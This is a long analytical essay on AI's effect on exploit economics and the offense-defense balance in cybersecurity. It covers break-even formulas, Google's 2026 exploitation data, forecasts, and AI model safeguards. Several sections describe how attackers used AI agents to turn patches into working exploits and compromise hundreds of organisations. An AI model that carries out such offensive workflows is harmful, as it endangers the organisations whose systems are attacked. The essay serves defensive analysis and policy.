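An attacker also has to decide whether an attack is worth making in the first place. If L is what the attacker gains from each success, the expected profit from N targets is N × (pL − c) − C. Setting this to zero gives the number of targets needed to break even:

N* = C / (pL − c)

With the same p and c and an assumed L of $200,000, each target brings in $4,000 on average and costs $500 to attack, which leaves a profit of $3,500 before the price of the exploit. An attacker needs 29 targets to recover the price of a $100,000 exploit, but only two for a $5,000 exploit. If 20 companies use the software, the attacker would expect to lose $30,000 at the higher price and make $65,000 at the lower one.

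Cheap exploits could therefore expose a lot of software that attackers used to ignore. A rough guess is that the number of products with at least N customers is one million divided by N. If attackers could reach every customer, about 34,000 products would have the 29 or more customers needed to justify an expensive exploit, and 500,000 would have the two or more needed to justify a cheap one. The number of products worth attacking would rise almost fifteenfold, but their combined number of customers would rise by only about a quarter, because the newly attractive products have so few customers each.

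An attacker who breaks even on average still has a high risk of losing money. With 29 targets and a 2% chance each time, the attacker has a 56% chance of getting into none of them and losing about $114,500. The attacker with a $5,000 exploit and two targets fails 96% of the time but loses only $6,000. Somebody with $120,000 could make the first attempt once or the second 20 times, each time with a different exploit. Cheap exploits therefore let people with little money keep trying until something works.

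The formula also implies that if pL is less than c, this kind of attack loses money however many targets there are. With these values, that protects any victim worth less than $25,000. A free exploit wouldn't change that threshold, but a cheaper attempt would. If AI agents cut c from $500 to $50, victims worth as little as $2,500 would become profitable. So for small businesses, the cost of running each attack may matter more than the cost of the exploit.

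*Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) returns to the Russian criminal market from Allodi's 2017 study and finds some evidence that price affects use. As a rule of thumb, doubling an exploit's price halved the odds that attackers used it on a large scale. By that rule, cutting the price to a tenth would raise a 5% chance of large-scale use to about 34%. But this is a correlation, and the cheap exploits may have differed in other ways, such as being easier to use. The prices in the data also went no higher than $8,000, so the rule may not hold for a $100,000 exploit.

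### What else limits attackers

An attacker earns nothing from a break-in until they turn it into money. A ransomware gang has to spread through the victim's network, encrypt the data, negotiate and launder the payment. Security teams can still stop the attack during these steps. Cisco Talos (2026), Cisco's security research arm, found signs of preparation for ransomware in 18% of its cases in early 2026, but no gang deployed it because responders intervened early. In the first half of 2025, ransomware featured in half of its cases.

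Laundering costs money too. If launderers take 30% of each payment, L falls from $200,000 to $140,000, and the break-even numbers rise from 29 to 44 and from two to three.

Staffing also limits how many victims a gang can extort. With p at 2%, attacking 1,000 organisations would produce 20 break-ins. If a gang has enough people to extort five victims at a time, it has little use for the other 15 and would do better to pick the five richest. It can also sell the spare access to another gang, so a shortage of staff protects organisations less when access is easy to sell. Kutscher reports that one group sometimes hands a victim over to another in under 30 seconds. In 10% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, attackers got in through a foothold left by another attacker, up from 8% in 2024.

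The risk of arrest works like an extra cost per attempt. If a criminal would pay $1 million to avoid prison, a 0.1% chance of arrest per attempt adds $1,000 to c, and the expensive exploit needs 40 targets instead of 29. At 0.35%, the profit disappears even if the exploit is free. Once exploits are cheap, policing could deter more attacks than any further rise in exploit prices, but it does little against attackers whose governments protect them.

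Arrests also make criminals more careful about who they deal with. Allodi could join the Russian market in 2011 by registering under a false name. After the Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013, the market expelled inactive users and began to demand a trusted member's recommendation or proof of reputation. Allodi needed more than six months to get back in. AI models weaken this barrier, because a newcomer who can write an exploit with a model doesn't need an introduction to a seller.

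Automated attacks are also easier to detect, for now. Markovic reports Google's view that current AI attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders catch them. A criminal who needs only a few hours inside a network may accept that, but a spy may not. Kutscher reports that espionage groups in Mandiant's cases stayed undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all attackers. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as the models improve.

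Attackers also interfere with each other. One server that Google examined held scripts for removing rival attackers' webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder back into a hacked website. If cheap exploits bring more attackers to the same victims, the average gain per attacker should fall, and some of the new attacks will stop being worthwhile.

### Which attackers were limited by cost

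Exploit prices mostly did not limit large states. A spy agency often wants a single target, so it can't spread the cost of an exploit over many victims, but it may value that target very highly. If an exploit has a 20% chance of success, paying $1 million for it makes sense when the target is worth more than $5 million to the agency. If the price falls to $100,000, the target only has to be worth more than $500,000. The agency would have attacked a foreign defence ministry at either price, so the extra victims would be less important targets, such as the ministry's suppliers or a local journalist.

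Charrier and colleagues linked at least 10 of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to Chinese espionage groups, twice as many as in 2024 but fewer than the 12 in 2023. These groups seem to have become better at sharing exploits with each other, which already lowers each group's costs. In one 2025 campaign, China-linked spies stole intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code that could help them find new zero-days.

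States are also using AI to make up for their shortage of skilled people. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google thinks this would be impractical without AI. North Korea may also have been short of money, since Charrier and colleagues linked five zero-days to its groups in 2024 and none in 2025. The groups may instead have hidden them better.

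Exploit costs matter more to spyware firms because their products depend on exploits. Google's 2025 count of zero-days was the first in which these firms ranked ahead of state espionage groups. Suppose an exploit chain costs $2 million and lasts a year. To cover that cost, a firm with 20 customers has to earn $100,000 from each, while a firm with two has to earn $1 million from each. If the cost fell to $200,000, the smaller firm would need only $100,000 per customer. Smaller firms and poorer governments would gain the most, if making a chain reliable and stealthy also got cheaper.

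The best-organised criminals could already afford zero-days for popular software. Google linked nine zero-days to criminals in 2025, compared with five in 2024 and 10 in 2023. In 2025, a group that used the CL0P extortion brand exploited Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances, weeks before a patch was available. It then sent extortion emails to executives at numerous organisations. Under the assumed values from the break-even formula, cutting the price of an exploit from $100,000 to $5,000 raises the expected profit of a group that can reach 500 targets by only 6%, from $1.65 million to $1.745 million. For a group with 40 targets, the expected profit more than triples, from $40,000 to $135,000.

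Ordinary criminals often avoided the cost of exploiting new flaws by using old ones. On the market Allodi studied, renting an exploit kit, a ready-made package of exploits, for a three-week campaign cost about $700 on average, while single exploits cost about $3,000. None of the flaws was secret, and half of those in the kits had been public for more than nine months when they reached the market. Cheaper exploit writing mainly gives these buyers exploits for newer flaws, which work on more machines.

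Newcomers lacked skill and contacts more than money, and open-source AI tools now supply some of the skill. Markovic reports that the FBI issued an alert in November about one such tool, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against organisations in finance, healthcare, government and other sectors. These tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and adapt their tactics to what they find. But the public evidence mostly concerns people who were already skilled, including spies, so it isn't clear how many users are new to crime.

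The price of exploits therefore mainly limited mid-tier attackers: small spyware firms, governments that can't afford today's best products, and criminal groups that can run an attack but have only a few dozen suitable targets.

### Google's data for 2026

If cheaper exploits are changing attackers' choices, attackers should be exploiting more flaws, including some that were previously not worth the trouble. Google's September study allows a first test. Markovic reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Because the periods differ in length, the table shows monthly averages. The n-day row is all exploited flaws minus zero-days.

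| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | about 8 | about 11 |
| N-days | about 3 | about 7 |
| Rated high-risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| All other ratings | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Exploitation rose by two-thirds, and n-days account for at least half of the increase. This fits Google's conclusion that the growth did not come from "a flood of new zero-days" (quoted in Greig, *Google*, 2026).

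The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited did not rise. It was 0.23% in 2026, compared with about 0.26% in 2025, using Qualys's total of 48,172 disclosures for that year. The 2026 figure is slightly understated because attackers had only a few weeks to exploit flaws disclosed in August.

The last two rows of the table show that all of the growth was in high-risk flaws, which according to Greig are those that attackers can exploit reliably, often on a wide scale, and with a direct effect on the victim. Exploitation of other flaws did not change. So far, attackers seem to be using more of the most useful flaws, with no visible move towards flaws they used to ignore. This is what we would expect if staffing and cashing out still limited them, since a gang that can handle only a few victims has little reason to use less useful flaws.

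The increase could have come from cheaper exploit writing, or from defenders' own AI searches giving attackers more good flaws to choose from. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium-risk and 39% as low-risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. Publishing thousands of flaws that are more serious could lead to more attacks even if exploits cost as much to write as before.

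The increase in zero-days depends heavily on one month. In its November report, Google reported 22 for August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. The average for January to August was 11 a month, but without August it falls to about nine. August could be the start of a steep rise, or it could be a cluster from a few investigations or exploit chains.

The doubling of disclosures is even weaker evidence about attackers. According to Greig, many of the new disclosures came from a handful of companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink. Submissions to the US government's vulnerability database had already grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, mostly before AI did much of the searching.

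### Two cases of attackers using AI

In May 2026, Google reported its first case of a criminal zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. The tool's developer had written an exception into the code that wrongly trusted certain logins. Traditional testing tools tend to miss logic mistakes like this.

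Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped with the exploit, though it didn't think the model was its own Gemini. The script contained long explanatory comments, a textbook style of programming and an invented severity score. Several criminal groups planned to use it together in a mass attack. Google says discovering the exploit first may have prevented the attack, and it worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the attackers' mistakes probably hindered them too.

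The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid password, so it made stolen passwords more useful rather than replacing them. Suppose a criminal has working passwords for 1,000 systems and two-factor authentication protects 600 of them. The exploit raises the number open to attack from 400 to all 1,000. In cases like this, a cheaper exploit also makes passwords worth more to attackers. Statistics that count each break-in under one route can't show that the attacker needed both a password and an exploit.

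According to The Next Web, Google described the group behind it as having "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation". The case is good evidence that AI can help experienced criminals find a zero-day, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have afforded one before.

The second case, exploit_agent, is closer to what the break-even formula predicts. Google reported this AI framework in November after finding it on a server that the attackers had left exposed to the internet. The framework continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, identified the likely flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Two months earlier, Google had said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind.

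A setup like this lowers both C and c, because nobody has to write the exploits or launch them. The operator also appeared interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, which fits a fall in costs, since a school's website is probably worth far less than a bank's. However, the framework targeted popular applications, and a comment in one of its files called it a "pilot". The server held data stolen from victims, but it also held tools for guessing passwords by brute force, and Google's account doesn't establish how much of the data came from exploits the AI had written.

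Riley also describes a larger campaign against PaperCut, software for managing printers. Attackers had exploited two flaws in it as zero-days in late August. Four days after the flaws became public, another campaign began that eventually hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the attackers gained control of the whole network within minutes. The security firm GreyNoise believes they used AI models to build their exploits. Researchers working for defenders had used AI to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure, so GreyNoise's belief is plausible even without direct proof.

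### What the counts miss

Charrier and colleagues warn that their figure of 14 zero-days in firewalls and other edge devices in 2025 is probably too low, because most of these devices can't run the usual monitoring software. They also think attackers have become better at hiding browser exploits, which made up less than 10% of the year's zero-days. The undercount could be largest for little-used software, since a small firm with an obscure product is less likely to call in a company like Mandiant. Attackers could therefore be moving towards such software without the change showing up in Google's data.

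AI's role is even harder to see. Google identified the May exploit as AI-written from its style, including comments that anyone could remove before using the script. Google learned about exploit_agent from a badly secured server. More careful attackers would leave neither clue, so the known cases are a minimum and probably come disproportionately from careless people. But counting published exploit code would exaggerate what attackers can do. Markovic notes that defenders now face a flood of AI-written exploits that do not work.

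Cloud companies often fix flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE number, so attacks on those flaws may not appear in the totals either. Google's figure of 141 covers only flaws that both became public and came under attack in 2026. If AI helps criminals write exploits for flaws from 2023 that nobody exploited at the time, the figure won't include those attacks.

A more basic problem is that the totals count flaws, not victims. Allodi cites a study of 20 zero-days in which two accounted for millions of attacks, one for about 20,000, and the other 17 or so for a few dozen. All of them would count equally in Google's figures. More recently, Kutscher reports that at least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software as a zero-day in early 2025, and six more exploited it after the patch came out in April. If cheaper exploits had brought in 40 groups instead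 of 10, the harm could have been several times greater, but the flaw would still have counted once.

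## What the numbers predict when combined

AI has lowered costs for both attackers and defenders, so a forecast has to start from what happens when both sides search harder for vulnerabilities. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 zero-day model, growing investment on both sides favours attackers first and defenders later. When the model was published, automated tools still missed much of what people could find.

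### When more searching helps defenders

Suppose a product contains N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If attackers put in A units and defenders put in D, the expected number of zero-days that attackers end up with is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attackers' total is the number of flaws they find multiplied by the share that defenders have missed. With equal effort, this total peaks when each side has found half the flaws. If attackers put in half or twice as much effort as defenders, it still peaks when defenders have found half.

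Garfinkel and Dafoe made three simplifying assumptions. The two sides find flaws independently, nobody adds new ones, and each unit of effort finds as many as the last until none are left. Allowing for overlapping discoveries or diminishing returns didn't change the basic pattern. They also give four conditions that together are enough to produce it in any kind of conflict. For software, these amount to:

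- Attackers get almost nothing from a flaw that defenders have also found.
- With enough effort, defenders can find every flaw.
- At some lower level of effort, attackers are likely to have found a flaw that defenders missed.
- Attackers achieve almost nothing without such a flaw, and something significant with one.

The first condition fails where users don't install fixes. The second fails where programmers add flaws faster than defenders find them. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if their tools could outpace new flaws. The argument also depends on defenders responding to a growing risk in time, and Murphy and Stone expect only the largest technology companies to do so.

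*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models repeated rounds of testing and repairing AI systems. It proves that defenders eventually block every possible attack if the set of attacks is fixed, each has some minimum chance of discovery per round, and repairs work and last. With 1,000 possible attacks and a minimum chance of 1%, the paper's bound gives at least a 95% chance of finishing within 991 rounds. If new flaws keep adding to the set, defenders can eventually block any particular attack but never have all of them blocked at once. Most software in use is closer to this case, because its makers keep changing it.

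### A model in which new flaws keep arriving

The model below is an illustration, and all its values are assumptions. Programmers add g flaws a year. Attackers find each flaw at a rate of a per year, and defenders find and fix each one at a rate of d per year, whether or not attackers know about it.

Let U be the number of flaws that neither side has found. In the long run, as many flaws leave this group as enter it, so g = (a + d) × U. Let K be the attackers' stock, meaning the unfixed flaws they know about. They gain a × U a year and lose d × K to fixes. Setting these equal gives:

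K = a·g / ((a + d)·d)

The table uses g = 100.

| | a | d | Flaws neither side has found | Attackers' stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.2 | 333 | 167 |
| Attackers five times faster | 0.5 | 0.2 | 143 | 357 |
| Defenders five times faster | 0.1 | 1.0 | 91 | 9 |
| Both five times faster | 0.5 | 1.0 | 67 | 33 |

When both sides speed up equally, attackers still know roughly a third of all unfixed flaws, but the number of unfixed flaws falls from 500 to 100. If defenders became three times as fast, the number would eventually fall to 167, so even attackers who found every flaw instantly would know no more flaws than they did at the start.

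In this model, an equal speed-up also causes no temporary rise in danger, provided both sides speed up at the same moment. Attackers then find 167 flaws a year instead of 33, but defenders remove flaws from the attackers' stock at the same higher rate, so the stock stays the same size at first. It then shrinks because fewer undiscovered flaws remain for attackers to find.

The result changes if defenders are late:

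| Attackers' stock after | 0 years | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides speed up at once | 167 | 121 | 74 | 50 |
| Defenders speed up a year later | 167 | 263 | 142 | 79 |
| Defenders never speed up | 167 | 263 | 310 | 334 |

If defenders lag by a year, the stock takes about nine months to return to 167 after they catch up. A smaller speed-up for defenders has a similar effect. If attackers become five times faster and defenders three times faster, the stock rises to 183 after seven months, then falls to 76 in the long run.

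A limit on repairs can do more damage than a delay. To match a fivefold speed-up, defenders would have to fix about 353 flaws in the first year, compared with the usual 100. If they can still fix only 100 a year, and can't tell which flaws attackers know about, the stock of unfixed flaws approaches 357, the same as if defenders had never improved their searching. If new code adds 120 flaws a year under the same limit, the stock keeps growing by 20 a year.

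The 2026 figures look more like both sides speeding up than attackers speeding up alone. In the model, speeding up attackers alone doesn't change the number of flaws defenders fix. But public disclosures roughly doubled between January and August, while zero-day attacks rose much less. This is weak evidence, because nobody can count the zero-days that attackers haven't used.

Equal speed-ups never help attackers in this model because the model starts after they have had years to build up a stock of flaws. But if a product that nobody has searched before contains 500 flaws, and both sides start searching it at the faster rates, the attackers' stock rises from zero to 84 in about a year, then falls to 33. This rise and fall is Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, and it may apply to the many plugins and devices that researchers used to ignore.

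### A model with the opposite result

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, find that equal improvements in attackers' and defenders' AI can leave defenders much worse off. In their model, each attacker working on a flaw attracts others, while defenders have to discover the flaw and then get it through a repair queue. In their example, which uses assumed values, attackers exploit a flaw an average of 34 times before it is fixed. Doubling both sides' AI capabilities raises that average to infinity.

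The average number of times attackers exploit a flaw has no finite value when the number of attackers grows faster than either the discovery rate or the spare repair capacity. This is because a few flaws wait so long for a fix and attract so many attackers, not because attackers exploit every flaw infinitely often.

The example's speed-ups are unequal because new attackers arrive twice as fast, but each one still takes as long to exploit the flaw and leave. This raises the growth rate of the attacking group from 0.15 to 0.55, above the discovery rate, which only doubles from 0.25 to 0.50. If attackers also finished twice as fast, the paper's formula would give an average of about 6.6 exploits, compared with the original 34.

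Nobody has measured whether AI attracts new attackers faster than it helps existing ones finish their exploits. The average also stays finite in a second version of the model, where interest in a flaw fades over time. The advice about budgets holds in both versions. For a fixed total, defenders do best when their discovery rate equals their spare repair capacity, so a company with a long repair queue gains little by buying more AI search.

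### What the two-sided model leaves out

The two-sided model treats a flaw as gone once defenders have fixed it, so it ignores n-days, which are published flaws that some users haven't yet patched. Suppose half the machines still missing a fix install it every 30 days, and attacks start on day 5. The exposure formula then gives 39 days of exposure per fix. At 100 fixes a year, an average machine has about 11 usable n-days at any time. At 353 fixes, it has 38. An equal speed-up for attackers and defenders could therefore still bring a period of extra danger. The rise should be smaller than these figures suggest, since attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws.

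The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds half, attackers end up with 25 zero-days under this assumption, none if both sides find the same 50, and 50 if they find no flaws in common. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimised tools might produce more overlap than human researchers, which would help defenders. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) raises the opposite possibility, that randomness in AI output leads the two sides to different flaws. Two teams could test this by searching the same code with the same AI model and comparing their lists.

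Some flaws are also much harder to find than others. Suppose 80 of the 100 new flaws each year are easy to find, and AI makes both sides five times faster at finding those but no faster at finding the other 20. The attackers' stock of flaws falls from 167 to 60, but the share of hard flaws in it rises from 20% to 56%. Most of the remaining danger could therefore come from flaws that AI doesn't help find, even though defenders have gained overall.

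AI-written code could raise g, which would raise the attackers' stock in proportion. If three times as many new flaws arrive each year, a fivefold speed-up by both sides leaves attackers with a stock of 100 instead of 33. Murphy and Stone cite Lohn, who expects AI to produce more products to defend, and more complex ones. But AI could also check new code before release, which would lower g.

Finally, like the public totals, the model counts flaws and not victims.

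### What others have forecast

In most published forecasts, attackers gain first and defenders later, if at all. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that AI can shorten many of an attacker's tasks, while defenders still have to coordinate teams and install fixes carefully. It predicts that defenders will gain in the longer term only with sustained investment. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that AI had mostly helped defenders until then but that new models might help attackers more, partly because the most capable models were becoming more expensive to run.

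Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron gave a more dramatic warning in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), writing that the world might be facing "a singularity event for cyber attackers". They also sketched four stages of recovery. AI would first make individual researchers more productive, and companies would then make vulnerability research routine. Later, developers would find and fix flaws before release, and eventually customers might patch vendors' products themselves. They call all of this speculation.

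*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists 44 expected effects and concludes that cyber conflict has too many parts for a single answer on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. This complexity is a good reason to forecast each product separately, but it also makes the paper's conclusion almost impossible to refute.

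Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products, predicts in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026) that AI will eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, after a "critical window of risk". His forecast agrees with that of the National Academies, which doesn't sell security products, but warning of a temporary emergency could also help Google sell them.

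Forecasts about prices disagree more. Pesoli and colleagues expect raw reports to become cheap, while reports with solid evidence and a usable fix gain value. Two of the three authors hold positions at Bynario, and the third works at Vanta, which sells compliance software. Ellis expects the exploit market to split into a few very expensive chains and many cheap tools, with less in between.

Ondrej Vlcek of AISLE, which sells AI vulnerability discovery, accepts that shallow flaws have lost most of their value. But he argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that hard ones remain scarce. His evidence is that brokers now pay up to $9 million for a phone exploit chain, up from $2.5 million in 2019. This evidence is weak because the $9 million is an offer price rather than a documented sale. Crowdfense was also already advertising that price in 2024, according to Ellis, so it can't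 show how prices responded to the models of 2026.

Vlcek's better evidence is that different analysis systems produce lists of flaws that barely overlap, even on identical code. If that is generally true, attackers and defenders will often miss flaws that the other side finds, and hard-to-find flaws will stay useful for longer. AISLE has a commercial interest in this claim, since it wants customers to buy another search system. Vlcek also warns that defenders who use the same public model as attackers achieve only a tie. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, though, a tie in which both sides find the same flaws leaves attackers with no zero-days, so they can exploit a flaw only until users install the fix.

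### How the forecasts have done so far

The best test so far is the PaperCut campaign of August 2026. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how one operator set a few hundred AI agents to work on two newly disclosed flaws in the software. Starting from an empty workspace, the agents built a test lab, wrote exploits and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The campaign eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The operator used a cheap open-weight model, so the rising cost of frontier models was not an obstacle.

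Ezra and Zhang published their account through Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in security companies, but the figures come from GreyNoise's investigation.

| Forecast | What happened in 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and Stone, August 2025: more and faster attacks on organisations that patch late | The PaperCut campaign hit schools days after disclosure | Fits, though one campaign is not a trend |
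| CNAS, September 2025: new models may help attackers more | Attackers exploited two-thirds more flaws a month, while disclosures also doubled | Undecided |
| Schneier, Adkins and Evron, October 2025: AI gives ordinary criminals rare skills | One operator attacked hundreds of organisations, but mostly known flaws drove the rise in exploitation | Partly right, with no "singularity" |
| deSouza, April 2026: a dangerous period, then safer code | Exploitation rose, and it is too early to judge the second part | Half tested |
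| Pesoli and colleagues, May 2026: evidence and fixes gain value | Google suspended its open-source bounty, then raised some Chrome rewards | Fits bounties, untested for exploits |

Pesoli and colleagues deserve less credit for predicting Google's spring bounty cuts because their paper already cites those cuts. The October changes are a fairer test of their forecast. Ellis's and Vlcek's forecasts about exploit prices have no score because no established broker has published a comparable price list since 2024.

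According to Verizon's figures, organisations were already falling behind on patching by October 2025. *AI Could Find Flaws Faster Than IT Can Patch in 2027* (Lojo, 2026) was therefore out of date when it appeared, since it forecasts that discovery will overtake patching in 2027.

The most encouraging number for defenders comes from VulnCheck, as reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck concluded that AI was helping research more than exploitation for now. But 1% isn't obviously low, because it is about four times the share of all newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited in Google's 2026 data. The two firms count differently, so this doesn't prove that attackers prefer AI-found flaws.

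### Forecasts for 2028

Attackers will probably be able to do more harm overall in 2027, because repairs and updates have not sped up as much as searching for vulnerabilities and writing exploits. After that, whether the potential harm rises or falls should depend on the product. The forecasts below compare how much harm attackers could do in 2028 and in 2025 for the same spending on each side. The probabilities are judgements, not results from the model.

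| Product | Harm for the same spending | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date browsers and phones | Lower | 65% |
| Enterprise edge devices | Higher | 80% |
| Open-source libraries with paid maintainers | Lower | 65% |
| Open-source libraries run by volunteers | Higher | 70% |
| Unmaintained equipment | Higher | 95% |

#### Browsers and phones

Browsers and phones come closest to an equal speed-up for attackers and defenders. Their makers can run the best models on their own code, pay large bounties and send out updates automatically. If half of the devices still unpatched get the fix every two days and attacks start on day 5, the exposure formula gives an average of about half a day of danger per device. Makers can also remove a whole class of flaws with one design change, and Ellis thinks AI is reducing the time this takes from years to months.

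Sellers of exploit chains also have to keep them working. Ellis argues that for well-protected products, it takes 12 to 18 months for upkeep to cost more than finding the flaws and building the chain did. Frequent updates would raise the cost of upkeep further.

The main reason to doubt this forecast is that exploit chains have become cheap to build. XBOW's Chrome chain cost about $46,000, and AI may soon maintain chains as well as build them. If the cost of new chains falls faster than makers remove the flaws they need, spyware firms could serve many more customers before the supply runs down. The forecast excludes phones that no longer receive updates, because they belong with unmaintained equipment.

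#### Enterprise edge devices

Firewalls and remote-access gateways have much weaker repair systems than browsers and phones. Ellis doubts that the benefits defenders have seen in browsers and phones will carry over to these products, and cites Google's 2025 data as evidence that they haven't so far. For one Cisco flaw, half the affected machines still lacked the fix after 232 days. If machines are patched at that pace and attacks begin on day 5, the exposure formula gives about 330 days of danger per machine.

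If attackers become five times faster and defenders only twice as fast, the attackers' stock in the two-sided model rises from 167 to 219 after about 17 months. It takes more than five years to fall back below 167, and eventually falls to 139. Including n-days would make the outcome worse for defenders.

Automatic updates could change this, but many companies will distrust them or keep devices they bought years ago. Four-fifths seems about right because two or three years is a short time to replace those devices.

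#### Open-source libraries

The best-maintained libraries may follow the same pattern as browsers. AI has found plenty of flaws in curl but no serious ones in recent years. The evidence from FFmpeg is less reassuring. Anthropic's AI search found several important flaws there in the spring, and in August AISLE announced at least six more that received CVE numbers, some of high or critical severity. Because the two companies used different systems, comparing their results isn't a clean test of whether flaws are running out, but they clearly hadn't run out by August.

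Volunteer projects have the same limit on repairs that hurt defenders so much in the model. If attackers become five times faster and repairs stay at 100 a year, the attackers' stock more than doubles. This forecast is most likely to be wrong if governments or companies start paying the maintainers, or if AI-written patches are quick to review.

Even in well-known projects, attacks can begin before a fix is released. Ezra and Zhang report that details of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, leaked before the patch in October 2026. Attackers were trying to exploit the flaws 12 hours before the fix came out. A fix to a library then has to reach every product that contains the library, so the harm depends partly on companies that the maintainers have never contacted.

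#### Unmaintained equipment

If nobody repairs or changes a product, the share of its flaws that attackers know after t years is 1 − e^(−at). If a is 0.1, they know 39% after five years. If AI raises a to 0.5, they know 39% after one year and 92% after five. More searching by defenders doesn't help in this case, and it could hurt if they publish flaws that nobody will fix.

The break-even formula implies that cheap exploits also make many obscure devices worth attacking. Owners can still disconnect these devices, put them behind a firewall or replace them, but those who have kept them this long often can't afford to.

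The last stage of recovery in the Schneier essay offers some hope, since AI agents might write patches without the maker's help. The essay notes that it is unclear whether such patches would be correct and who would be liable for them. Owners would also need a way to install the patches, which many old devices don't provide.

### Changes in prices, bounties and delays to watch

No single change would settle any of these forecasts. Falling exploit prices are ambiguous unless the contract terms are also known. The thresholds below are judgements based on earlier figures.

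| Forecast | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers and phones: price | Chains still cost millions, and buyers defer 70% or more of the payment | Sale prices halve while buyers defer the usual 40 to 50% |
| Browsers and phones: bounty | Google receives fewer full Chrome chains each year at the same or a higher reward | Researchers claim all four $250,000 awards every year |
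| Browsers and phones: delay | Makers ship fixes within a week of adding them to public code | Shipping still takes weeks, and attackers exploit the fixes in days |
| Edge devices: price | Non-exclusive firewall exploits fall well below $30,000 and more sellers appear | Prices rise above $200,000 on similar terms |
| Edge devices: bounty | Makers limit reports because they can't handle them | Makers pay more, yet repeated searches find fewer serious flaws |
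| Edge devices: delay | Half the machines still lack a fix after 100 days | The median falls below 14 days, as it has for laptops |
| Libraries: price | Plugin exploits get cheaper, while exploits for well-staffed projects don't | Both fall together, or plugin exploits become scarce |
| Libraries: bounty | Volunteer programmes stay closed while funded ones reopen | Volunteer programmes reopen and clear their backlogs |
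| Libraries: delay | Repair times fall at funded projects and grow at volunteer ones | Volunteers fix flaws as quickly as funded projects |
| Unmaintained equipment: price | Exploits for discontinued devices still sell years after disclosure | Sellers drop them because few devices remain online |
| Unmaintained equipment: bounty | Nobody pays for reports or patches | Governments or insurers pay for patches that owners install |
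| Unmaintained equipment: delay | At least 9% of cases remain open a year after CISA lists a flaw | The share falls below 5% |

The last row is an imperfect measure because Qualys's figures also include machines whose owners haven't installed an available fix. A direct count of discontinued devices reachable from the internet would be better.

Some of this evidence should arrive soon. Google has promised news of its open-source bounty in the first quarter of 2027. Verizon's next report should cover the year to October 2026, including the first six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If that report shows a median time to install fixes above 43 days and fewer than 26% of flaws fully fixed, organisations will have fallen further behind in the year that AI made exploits much cheaper to write.

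## Where safeguards on AI models matter most

AI companies can stop their models from helping attackers, but the same controls can stop defenders from finding or testing flaws. Safeguards help most when the cost of exploits was limiting attackers, freely available models can't yet provide the same help, and defenders use the delay to fix flaws.

A simple formula combines these conditions. Let H be the extra harm attackers would do with the model, s the share of it they could do anyway with another tool, and f the share that fixes would prevent if attackers had to wait. Let D be the harm that results from getting in defenders' way. Then:

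Net benefit = H × (1 − s) × f − D

As an invented example, suppose H is $10 million. If s is 20%, f is 90% and D is $1 million, the safeguard prevents a net $6.2 million of harm. If s is 80%, f is 50% and D is $2 million, it does $1 million more harm than good. H should be small for large spy agencies, which could already afford exploits, and larger for small spyware firms, poorer governments and mid-sized criminal groups.

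### How AI companies control access

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme started with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

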